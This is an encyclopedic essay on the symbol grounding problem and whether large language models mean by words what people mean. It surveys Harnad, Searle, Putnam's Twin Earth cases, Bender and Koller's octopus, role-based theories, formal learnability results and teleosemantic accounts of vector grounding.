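# Symbol grounding in large language models, and whether they mean by words what people mean

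## The question and what sharing a meaning could amount to

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer helpfully and accurately. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models learn words mainly from what people have written, without having grown up among the things the words describe. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether a model's words are about anything. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 when he asked how symbols in a system can be about things in the world without an outside interpreter giving them that meaning. Researchers also disagree about whether a model's words, if they are about something, mean what people mean by them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of researchers in natural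 language processing, about half of whom agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

When a person tells a model to avoid harm and the model agrees, do they mean the same thing by "harm"? Developers already depend on the answer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a constitution for it, a long document in ordinary English about how the model should behave, which asks Claude not to do, write or say harmful things. It explains that harm can be physical, psychological, financial or societal, and can fall on users, bystanders, animals or Anthropic itself. How much a harm weighs depends on how likely, severe and reversible it is, and on whether the person at risk consented. But this explanation consists of more words, such as "severe" and "consented", which raise the same question. Anthropic also leaves grey areas to the model's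 judgement, such as whether it is harmful to tell someone which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed. The instruction works only if the model judges such cases roughly as Anthropic would.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) presents a formal model of a system that infers what people want from what they do. What people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so a system that ignores differences in concepts gets their values systematically wrong.

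### Three questions

People tend to treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ: whether the model's word means anything, whether it means the same as the person's word, and whether anyone could tell.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a model's words mean nothing, because a word refers only if its user has the right sort of intention, which models lack. If that is correct, the model's "harm" does not mean what anyone else's does, because it has no meaning at all. The model might still help and decline in exactly the cases where a careful person would, and that would be enough for a user who wanted only that behavior.

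Two people can also both mean something by a word without meaning the same thing. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a tall thin glass and a short wide one will insist that the tall glass has more. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the child lacking the concept of volume, which the adult has. People still take the child to mean something by "more".

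How to tell whether a model shares our meanings is a separate question from what sharing them would amount to. Good answers are evidence of a shared meaning, but Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, warn that quite different mechanisms can produce the same right answers. One of their examples involves stories that test whether a reader can track someone else's false belief. In 2023 one researcher found that GPT-3 did about as well on them as nine-year-olds. Another then changed small details of the stories, and performance fell sharply. GPT-3 is long out of date, and its failure is weak evidence about current models, but the problem of inferring a mechanism from correct answers remains. The philosopher Donald Davidson offered one way around it with his principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to assume that a speaker is largely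 consistent and largely right about the world.

The one firm link between the three questions is that a word with no meaning cannot share one.

### How a language model gets its words

Software first cuts text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or parts of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes pretraining, the stage in which the network processes a vast body of text and code, often trillions of words. At each position, the network estimates the probability of every possible next token given the ones before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", most of the probability should go to "be". When the estimates are poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights, the numbers attached to the network's connections, and the cycle repeats over a very large number of examples.

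Inside the network every token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. Why a list of numbers should capture anything about a word is easiest to see in an older and cruder method, where one simply counts how often a word turns up near certain others. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, give these invented counts:

| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
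|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a vector. A common measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|). For counts like these, it ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same direction). For "dog" and "cat" it is (50×48 + 77×4 + 3×2) / (91.9 × 48.2), or about 0.61. For "cat" and "bird" it is about 0.06. By this measure, "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "bird", and the counting can be done without ever having seen an animal.

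Modern networks learn their vectors by prediction instead of counting, and the individual numbers no longer have meanings as readable as "near 'paws'". The vectors also change with context. A mechanism called attention mixes information from the surrounding tokens into each token's vector, layer after layer. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" comes to carry information about the class.

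Pretraining produces a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on sample conversations, people's rankings of its answers, and automatic feedback, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests. Millière and Buckner therefore object to the argument that a model merely predicts tokens and so cannot do anything more sophisticated. They call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out the later training and wrongly treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does.

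Many current models take in images as well as text, and many act through tools, searching the web or running code. Rane and colleagues regard the link between words and pictures as a first step towards the kind of grounding people have. Part of the dispute is whether images and tools give models the right kind of contact with the world, or enough of it.

### Reference, truth, role and intention

People who argue about what models mean are often arguing about different things. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or things it picks out, as "Paris" picks out a city. The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true, and they depend on reference. For example, whether "Paris is flooded" is true depends on the state of whichever city the name picks out.

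Conceptual role is the pattern of inferences and associations that a word or concept takes part in. For example, people move from "this will harm her" to "she has a reason to object" and "you had better have a good excuse". Some theorists think this pattern is most of what meaning is. Piantadosi and Hill, whose case Millière and Buckner set out, observe that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although it refers to nothing.

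Finally, a speaker's intention is what the speaker is trying to refer to or communicate, which can differ from the standard meaning of the words. For example, someone might say "see you Tuesday" when they intend to refer to Wednesday.

### Four standards of sameness

Each of these ideas suggests a test for whether two speakers mean the same by a word. Four are worth keeping apart:

- Same reference. Both words pick out the same thing, kind or property.
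- Same extension over actual cases. Both words are true of exactly the same things among those that actually exist.
- Same conceptual role. Both speakers connect the word to the rest of their vocabulary by the same inferences and associations.
- Use close enough for a given purpose. The speakers apply the word, and respond to it, alike enough for whatever they are trying to do.

Reference and extension are different standards for sharing a meaning, as the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" show. Suppose every animal that has one organ has the other. Then the two phrases are true of exactly the same animals, but they pick out different properties. If there were an animal with a heart and no kidneys, only the first phrase would be true of it.

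Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier whose label "wolf" came to track the snow in the background of wolf photographs. If all the wolves in its pictures stand in snow and nothing else does, the classifier labels every picture correctly. A picture of a wolf on grass would reveal the error. Any test of a model covers a finite number of actual cases, and the model can get all of them right while tracking something else.

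In everyday life, people treat a word's meaning as shared when they use the word in similar enough ways. One person hears "apple" and thinks of something red and sweet, and another thinks of something green and tart, but as Rane and colleagues say, the two still understand each other well enough.

### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam devised two cases in which one of these standards is met and another is not. In one, a planet called Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a compound other than H₂O that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. The inhabitants speak English and call it "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, an Earth speaker and an exact double on Twin Earth would have associated the same beliefs and feelings with "water". Putnam held that their words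 nonetheless referred to different liquids. If someone had shipped a barrel of XYZ to Earth that year and people there had called it water, they would have been mistaken, although no one alive could have shown it.

Putnam's other case comes from ordinary life. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of each was the same, a common tree that sheds its leaves. Still, when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm he would have been wrong. His word referred to elms because he belonged to a community that includes people who can tell the two trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. The New Statesman (2025) gives the example of a person who cannot tell one variety of mushroom from another but can still refer to chanterelles by saying "chanterelle".

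The standards give different verdicts on the two cases, treating both planets as actual:

| Standard | "Water" on Earth and on Twin Earth | "Elm" from Putnam and from a forester |
|---|---|---|
| Same reference | No | Yes |
| Same extension over actual cases | No | Yes |
| Same conceptual role | Yes, inside the speakers' heads | No |
| Use close enough | For drinking, but not for chemistry | For ordering a table, but not for felling a tree |

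Putnam's and the forester's words can have the same extension even though the two would sort a pile of leaves differently, because an extension consists of what a word is true of, and a speaker can misapply a word. An experimenter who asks a model to label examples observes only how the model applies the word. To infer the extension, the experimenter must also judge which labels are mistakes.

Putnam's cases support semantic externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, history or community. This view is about as widely accepted as any in the philosophy of language, and the philosopher Sarah Sawyer wrote in the New Statesman, "We're all externalists now." Putnam needed only the vaguest knowledge of elms to refer to them, provided he belonged to the right community, and a model trained on that community's writing might seem to qualify as well. In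 *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use externalism to explain how people and AI systems could share concepts, and complain that existing theories of meaning rely too heavily on the human case. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* also accepts externalism, but holds that a speaker who borrows a word's reference must intend to use it as others do. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the worry that reference becomes too thin if it is only a historical line from a model's output back through its training data to some human use.

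Thin reference would guarantee little in practice. Putnam's "elm" refers to elms even though he can't tell them from beeches, so he could well cut down a beech when sent to fell an elm. Similarly, a model's "harm" might refer to harm because of the millions of people who wrote its training text, and the model might still be bad at recognising harm when it arises.

This is roughly why Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, keeps two aspects of meaning. Wide meaning depends on what the words refer to. Narrow meaning depends only on what is in the speaker's head, and Block identifies it with conceptual role. He imagines a teenager who idolises Michael Jackson, and the teenager's double on Twin Earth, who idolises a lookalike. Both say "Michael Jackson struts". If the lookalike cannot strut and relies on a stuntman, the teenager's sentence is true and the double's is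 false. But the two fans daydream alike and buy the same concert tickets, and their shared narrow meaning explains why. Conceptual role is usually the better guide to what a speaker will do, but hardly any two speakers give a word the same role.

### If every inference counts

If a word's role includes every inference it figures in, the result is meaning holism, on which a change in the meaning of one word changes the meanings of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014, revised October 2026) shows how the connections spread from "squirrel" to "animal", from "animal" to "koala", and from "koala" to "Australia".

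The standard objection is that no two people would then mean the same by anything. Someone who learned that the Seattle zoo has four elephants would change what they mean by "elephant". If I said that dogs make good pets and you denied it, we would mean different things by "dog" and so would not disagree. Communication would succeed only between people who already believed all the same things. A model does not share our meanings by this standard, but neither do any two people whose beliefs differ, so the standard does not distinguish models from people.

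An obvious repair is to count only the inferences that belong to a word's meaning, not those that report facts about the world. This requires a principled distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and W. V. Quine's 1951 attack on that distinction persuaded many philosophers that there is none. Some have since become more hopeful, but there is still no agreed way to make the distinction. *Holism* (Block 1998) lists other responses. Holists can accept that changing a belief and changing a meaning are the same thing. They can split meaning into two factors, as in the case of the teenagers. Or they can replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity.

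Similarity is the most popular of these and sounds like common sense, but it is hard to spell out. We might say that a husband and wife mean nearly the same by "cat" because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets, but this assumes they mean the same by "mammal" and "pet", which a holist denies. For some words, people's beliefs also differ widely. A person who has never been to Omaha associates far less with the name than someone who grew up there.

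Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue more generally that similar things, unlike identical ones, are always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is rather like being dead, yet "Nixon is dead" is false of a comatose Nixon. A landscape with a tiger in it is much like the same landscape without one, but the difference matters. If a model's use of "harm" matched ours for injury and theft, and differed only in treating consent as irrelevant, its concept would be very similar to ours by most measures, but it would misapply the word to surgery, boxing and tattoos.

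Vectors seem to solve this problem by turning similarity into a number. Fodor and Lepore object that the number depends on which dimensions one chooses. The small table of animals supports them, since deleting the "paws" column raises the cosine for "cat" and "bird" from 0.06 to 0.62. Grindrod and colleagues reply that a word's position relative to other words matters, especially its nearest neighbours, and that one can compare neighbours even across spaces with different dimensions. The number of dimensions is then a practical choice, which one makes by testing how well the model performs. This reply works only partly for the animal table, though three words are far too few for a fair test. Deleting "paws" leaves "dog" as the nearest neighbour of "cat" but changes the nearest neighbour of "bird" from "dog" to "cat".

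Using Gertrude Stein's 522,000-word novel *The Making of Americans*, Grindrod and colleagues found that the word whose vector was closest to that of "know" was "understand", with a cosine of 0.952, which is encouraging. But the next closest was "it", at 0.943, ahead of "see" and "think". This suggests that words can have close vectors because they appear in similar contexts for reasons other than similar meaning. Larger corpora and better methods reduce this noise, but they would not help with Twin Earth, where "water" has the same neighbours on both planets and refers to different liquids.

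Bringing reference back in helps with the circularity. Suppose externalist arguments have already established that the husband and wife both use "cat" to refer to cats and "mammal" to refer to mammals. Then their beliefs that cats are mammals have the same truth conditions, and we can count how many such beliefs they share without assuming what we set out to prove. But similarity of role now depends on sameness of reference, so for a language model we must first settle what its words refer to, if anything.

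Similarity alone doesn't settle which shared beliefs matter, but the purpose of an exchange can. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks whether you take sugar in your coffee. You both need to agree that sugar is sweet and what it looks like, but not where it comes from. Likewise, if a model answers a shop's emails, its understanding of "harm" needs to match its employer's on rude replies and leaked addresses. If it works unsupervised for days on a hospital's records, the two need to match on far more, including cases nobody thought to list. People already share much of this agreement. They differ measurably over even common words, but Rane and colleagues point out that people learn a word like "apple" through similar bodies, upbringings and conversations, so they can safely trust each other to know what it means. Because a model doesn't come with that background,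 Rane and colleagues conclude that the standard of proof should be higher for a model than for another person.

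## The symbol grounding problem

### From the Chinese room to the dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following rules. He would look up the shapes of the incoming characters in a rulebook, copy out the characters it prescribed, and pass them back. With good enough rules, people outside would think a native speaker had written the answers, but Searle would understand nothing he had written. A computer following the same rules would do only what he did, so Searle concluded that it would not understand Chinese either.

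Harnad accepted this conclusion in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Searle was arguing against the claim that a computer must have a mind if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, while Harnad asked what a system would need before its symbols could have meanings of their own. He had in mind the classical AI programs of the time, which he called symbol systems. Their symbols are arbitrary marks, like the word "horse", which looks nothing like a horse. The programs combine these symbols using explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes, and an outsider can systematically interpret the results as statements about the world.

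His argument comes down to four premises:

- A symbol system handles its symbols only by their shapes.
- All it can offer by way of explaining a symbol is more symbols.
- Passing from symbol to symbol never arrives at what any of them is about, unless some already have a meaning.
- The meanings of people's own thoughts do not depend on someone else interpreting them.

If these claims are true, the symbols in a symbol system mean something only to the people who read them, like the words in a book, and human thought must involve more than manipulating symbols.

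Harnad supports the claim about passing from symbol to symbol with the example of a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who tried to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up one string of unknown characters and find only more unknown characters. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps possible, since people have deciphered ancient scripts and secret codes by drawing on a first language and a lifetime of experience. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary, and a symbol system is closer to that position.

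He argues least for his premise about people, which is that we know at first hand that our sentences mean what we take them to mean. Davidson, who approached meaning through what an interpreter could discover, gives some reason to be less sure that what a sentence means is so separate from how it can be interpreted.

Harnad thought the hard part was explaining how a system picks out the things its symbols refer to, such as horses. The standard reply in 1990 was that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way, for instance by attaching a camera. Harnad thought this hid the difficulty, because if something already connected each entry in the Chinese dictionary to the right objects, a learner would hardly need the definitions.

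### Icons, categories and zebras

Harnad's own solution begins with two human abilities. People can discriminate, which means telling whether and how much two things look alike, and identify, which means giving the same name to everything of one kind. He proposed that people discriminate by directly comparing iconic representations, which are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These copies are little use for naming, though, because there are too many of them and the horse-like ones blend into the donkey-like ones.

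Naming requires categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things people might confuse with them. Harnad thought most of these representations were learned by trial and error, and suggested neural networks as the mechanism. A network would receive icons and feedback on their names, and adjust its weights until it named them correctly.

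Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, words defined in terms of them can be grounded too. Harnad's example is "zebra", defined as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from this definition, provided they could already recognise horses and stripes. Harnad thought that a categorical representation alone has no more meaning than a camera image. In his view, meaning comes when the system combines names into propositions and can also discriminate, identify and describe the things the names refer to. He added that even this would not guarantee that the system subjectively experienced meaning, but that it was as close as anyone could hope to get.

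*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that this solution fails even for classical symbols, and that the vectors inside language models raise a new version of the problem.

### How many words need direct grounding

If definitions can pass meaning along, how many words must a person learn in some other way before a dictionary can supply the rest? In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues treated four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. They repeatedly removed words that defined nothing else, which left a kernel of roughly a tenth of the dictionary. Within the kernel, they looked for the smallest set of words that breaks every circle of definitions. If "large" is defined as "big" and "big" as "large", for example, a reader has to know one of them already.

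| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (approximate) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (approximate) |

About 1.5% of the words, or fewer, would be enough. No particular words are required, since each dictionary has a vast number of smallest sets. Finding one is computationally hard, so for the two larger dictionaries the researchers accepted a nearly optimal one.

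The figures depend on generous simplifications. The analysis used only the first meaning of each word and treated a definition as an unordered collection of content words, ignoring grammar and words like "if" and "not". Real definitions are also approximate. Putnam could have known every word in a dictionary's entry for "beech" and still been unable to find one in a wood. The researchers say that a grounding set would be enough in principle, though not necessarily in practice. Still, if Harnad's picture is even roughly right, a language model would not need direct contact with everything it talks about, and grounding a few hundred well-chosen words might be enough.

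In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2024) maintains that ChatGPT does not understand, for two reasons. It has no sensorimotor grounding, meaning it cannot recognise and act on the things its words refer to, and it does not feel like anything for ChatGPT to mean or understand a sentence. Harnad says nobody knows how it does so well without grounding or feeling, but he suspects that regularities inherent in language itself, visible only at very large scale, are helping.

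Harnad thinks the Chinese room argument works against a chatbot but would not work against a robot. Searle could carry out a chatbot's program by hand, because a program is the same whoever runs it. But seeing and moving are not just computation, so Searle could not become the robot by following its rules. The robot Harnad has in mind can do everything with objects that a person can. Current models that take in pictures and operate a web browser can do much less.

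Language models are not symbol systems in Harnad's sense, which complicates applying his 1990 argument to them. Harnad excluded neural networks at the time because their patterns of connection do not combine by formal rules, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* makes the same point about today's models. But the dictionary comparison does not require a symbol system. A model trained only on text learns how tokens relate to other tokens, so one can still ask how it could learn what any of them is about. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models get around the problem by using words that people have already grounded.

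### The octopus

The best-known version of the argument as applied to language models is the octopus story in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

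The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said on similar occasions. A may well be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say that A, if still alive, would then realize that the replies were not coming from B.

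The argument has three premises. Meaning is the relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which always concerns something outside language. A language model's training data contains only form. No amount of form alone carries enough information to recover the relation. So a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

The premise about training data is no longer true of the main chatbots. Bender and Koller used "language model" for a system trained only to predict strings, and they exempted systems that learn from more than that, such as photographs paired with text. They also allowed that unit tests, short pieces of code that state what a program should output, could give a learner partial grounding. Developers now train models on images, on people's ratings and on whether code works. The argument as stated therefore doesn't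 cover current models, but this doesn't show that they have enough of the right extra information, since a high rating for an answer about coconuts, for example, gives a model no contact with coconuts.

There is some evidence that networks use such information when they have it. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) traced how models connect words to a surrounding scene. They found that attention in the middle layers gathers information about the environment and uses it to predict the word, without any training aimed at grounding. This connects a word to the model's input, which is less than Harnad asked for but more than the octopus had.

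Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they prompted GPT-2 with the bear and the sticks, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears, explain how to build a catapult, write and run Java programs, and answer questions about photographs. Bender and Koller used all of these as examples of what form alone could not teach. Much of this success may be due to the additional training. But the bear and catapult tests require only words in reply, and people have written a lot about both subjects, so a model may not need anything beyond text to pass them.

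"Climbing towards NLU" argues that even a large amount of text would not be enough for the octopus to hold a conversation, because people constantly have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of remarks and replies. This overlooks generalisation. A network with a finite number of weights can reply sensibly to a remark that nobody has made before, and today's models routinely do. The paper's forecast about conversation therefore looks wrong. This does not affect its more basic point, that the octopus could not pick a coconut out of a heap of objects, because replying well and picking out the object are different abilities.

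### Meaning as a role among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller's octopus doesn't need to be able to identify a coconut to mean something by its words. They say that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. Piantadosi and Hill's examples include "perpetual motion machine", which has a meaning but refers to nothing, and "treaty", which doesn't just refer to a document, since a treaty stays in force if someone burns the paper it is written on.

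On their view, meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, even for concrete words. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. It is a stamp, roughly, because someone pays for it so that a letter will be delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. A model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has therefore learned an important part of what "stamp" means. Reference is another part of meaning, but it matters only for some words.

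Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these roles because the roles helped produce it. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them, and a learner might similarly work back from what people write to the concepts they were using. Whether a given model has done so is an empirical question that can be settled only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not by pointing to the training data or the objective. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but people are often in a similar position. Most people who talked about water before modern chemistry could not have said what it was made of, but they still meant something by the word.

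Some systems learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, with no dictionary or translated examples. Piantadosi and Hill count this as evidence that a word's meaning comes from its role in relation to other words, since the pattern of relations in one language is enough to find its counterpart in the other. Bender and Koller admit that highly accurate translation of this kind would seem to contradict their view, but suggest that it might instead show that translation does not require understanding. More translation data would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what meaning is.

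The philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism is a more social version of the role theory. It locates meaning in the inferences a community treats as correct. Saying "that's a dog" commits a speaker to "that's an animal", and others can hold the speaker to it. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) apply this theory to language models. Because inferentialism puts public norms ahead of private mental states, they can leave open whether models have minds or intentions. They look for the norms partly in people's rankings of a model's answers, and propose that truth for a model is a kind of consensus.

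One of their arguments is weak. They reject the theory that meaning consists in truth conditions partly because it would make models' language meaningless, which they find counterintuitive, but Harnad would readily accept that consequence. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* also objects, on Brandom's own terms, that being accountable for what one says requires genuine agency, which models may lack. Training can make a model retract a claim when someone shows that it contradicts another claim, but it is harder to say whether the model has thereby taken on a commitment or only behaves as if it had.

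The main objection to any pure role theory is that it doesn't settle what words refer to. Suppose all you know of "Castor" and "Pollux" is that each is the other's twin. If the two names were swapped, everything you know would still be true. Real vocabularies are much less symmetrical, which rules out many alternative interpretations. But the Twin Earth thought experiment shows that even a word with a rich role could refer to either of two different liquids, and the permutation argument extends the objection to whole languages.

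Piantadosi and Hill say that the right relationships let you determine what a word refers to. This is plausible for "stamp" if "letter" and "payment" already refer to letters and payments. If they don't, "stamp" is explained only by other words, as in Harnad's dictionary. So relationships can determine what a word refers to when other words already refer to things, but it is not obvious that they can do so otherwise. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests adding a condition on causes, so that a model's words have meaning if they show the right patterns of co-occurrence and those patterns have the right causes. Adding this condition gives up the idea that relations among words are sufficient for meaning.

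### What text can and cannot reveal

Several researchers have tried to replace the thought experiments with proofs. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) start from assertions in code, such as `x == 3`. They imagine a learner that can make unlimited queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer. To emulate a language, the learner must represent each expression in a way that shows whether any two expressions are equivalent.

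If every expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+2" does in arithmetic, the learner can succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order until it reaches the first with the same value as the target, then using that string's position as the target's representation. "2+2" and "4" then get the same number. Actual networks can do something similar. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that models trained only on expressions from a simple logical language of this kind learned to evaluate and compare them, but had trouble when values could vary with context.

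The negative theorem concerns such varying values. Suppose a program checks whether n < M, where M is a fixed quantity, possibly infinite, that is hidden from the learner. The learner must determine whether the check is true for every n. If it tries values of n up to 1,000 and gets "true" each time, M could still be either 1,001 or infinite. After any finite number of tries, a larger finite M remains possible, so the learner can never establish that the check and the word "True" are equivalent in every context.

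This limit is real, but it results from a demanding standard, which requires the learner to be right about every context. A person who could only try examples would face the same limit. If n can't exceed a million, however, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find M. The researchers do not claim a proof about English, although they expect a similar result to hold.

A more encouraging proof concerns entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, begin with speakers who pick at random from the sentences they believe. Having said "I have two cats", such a speaker is exactly as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, since both are certain to be on the list. "One is orange" will be on only some speakers' lists. For these speakers,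 a sentence x entails a sentence y if and only if

p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability of a text that starts with x followed by y. Nobody talks like this, so the proof then moves to speakers who try to be informative and brief. For them the condition becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Roughly, y adds nothing after x if it is as redundant there as it would be after itself. A perfect model of such speakers' text would therefore contain all the facts about which sentences entail which. Getting them by counting sentences is another matter. For four-word sentences one would need around 10¹⁰ sentences, about the size of GPT-3's training data, and for ten-word sentences around 10¹⁷. A model that generalises might need less.

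Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, using standard collections of sentence pairs. The test detected entailment well above chance, and generally did better with models that were better at predicting text. But on the broad collections the pattern was the reverse of the one predicted, with entailed sentences tending to be more probable than the theory allowed. This is probably because people repeat themselves, for example to explain or sum up. In one collection of news articles, nearly 2% of the sentences checked were entailed by the five before them, whereas speakers who avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000.

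So text does carry information about meaning, and models pick some of it up, though the theory of why it is there needed correcting. But this information concerns relations between sentences. It supports Piantadosi and Hill on whether models can learn roles, but it does not resolve the objection about reference, because someone can know that having two cats entails having a cat without knowing what a cat is.

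The most recent result is about what a speaker intends. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measure how uncertain an intended meaning M remains once one has the utterance U, and split this into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even when one also knows the context C, and it is usually small. The second is the uncertainty that only the context can resolve. Together they limit how often any system, however it is trained, could recover the intended meaning from the words alone.

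They tested this on about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun that viewers can supply from the scene. They calculated a maximum accuracy of about 93% for naming the right pronoun. Reading off the pronoun when it was there and guessing "I" when it wasn't gave 85%, and the six models they tried, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, did not do much better.

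Cheng and Cotterell take this to show that systems trained on text learn an impoverished representation of what speakers intend. But the ceiling applies equally to a person who reads one subtitle on a slip of paper, and that person knows what "you" means. Someone can know what words mean and still fail to work out what a speaker meant by them on one occasion. In use, a model usually has some context, such as the earlier conversation and any documents or images the user has supplied. The more context it has, the less the ceiling for isolated utterances limits what it can work out.

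## Content from causal links and training

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply Harnad's question to systems that compute with vectors. Their "vector grounding problem" is whether a text-trained model's vectors for "dog" and "uranium" are about dogs and uranium, or only about patterns in language. Their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023 and appeared in a journal in February 2026. It argues that text-trained models can have internal states that are about the world, whether or not anyone interprets them, and that if those states help produce the model's words, the words are about the world too. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand anything, have minds or are conscious.

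### Five things called grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things:

- Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to what it is about. It connects the word "Paris" to the city, and a map of Paris to the same city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perception and movement, as "football" is connected to the feel of kicking and the sight of a pitch.
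- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other, for example asking someone to repeat a garbled remark.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, checked a patient's symptoms against a collection of rules about blood infections.

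Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations, as Harnad's dictionary does. MYCIN's rules don't help solve it unless something already makes them about infections. They allow one exception, for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license.

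They make the same objection to Harnad's own solution. Connecting "horse" to stored images of horses doesn't explain what makes the images about horses. In *Vector Grounding?*, a reply to the first version of the paper, Harnad (2023) said he had meant the capacity to recognise and handle the things themselves, not a link between two items in the head.

The disagreement is about whether reference requires direct contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it. Harnad holds that someone can learn from others what a word refers to only if they have grounded enough other words directly. Blind people can learn about colour from what others tell them because they have that base in their own experience, which a chatbot lacks. The uranium example shows only that a single word can refer without direct contact.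 Showing that a whole vocabulary can would require an account of reference that does not mention recognising or handling things.

### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. They propose two conditions.

The information condition requires the state to carry information about something in the world. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. By itself, this condition is too easy to meet, since every effect carries information about its cause. It also doesn't account for error, because smoke meets the condition but can't be mistaken about anything.

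The selection condition requires that evolution, learning or training preserved the state because carrying that information helped the system. This gives the state the function of carrying that information, just as hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping it. Anything with a function can fail to perform it. For example, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent what is there when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge.

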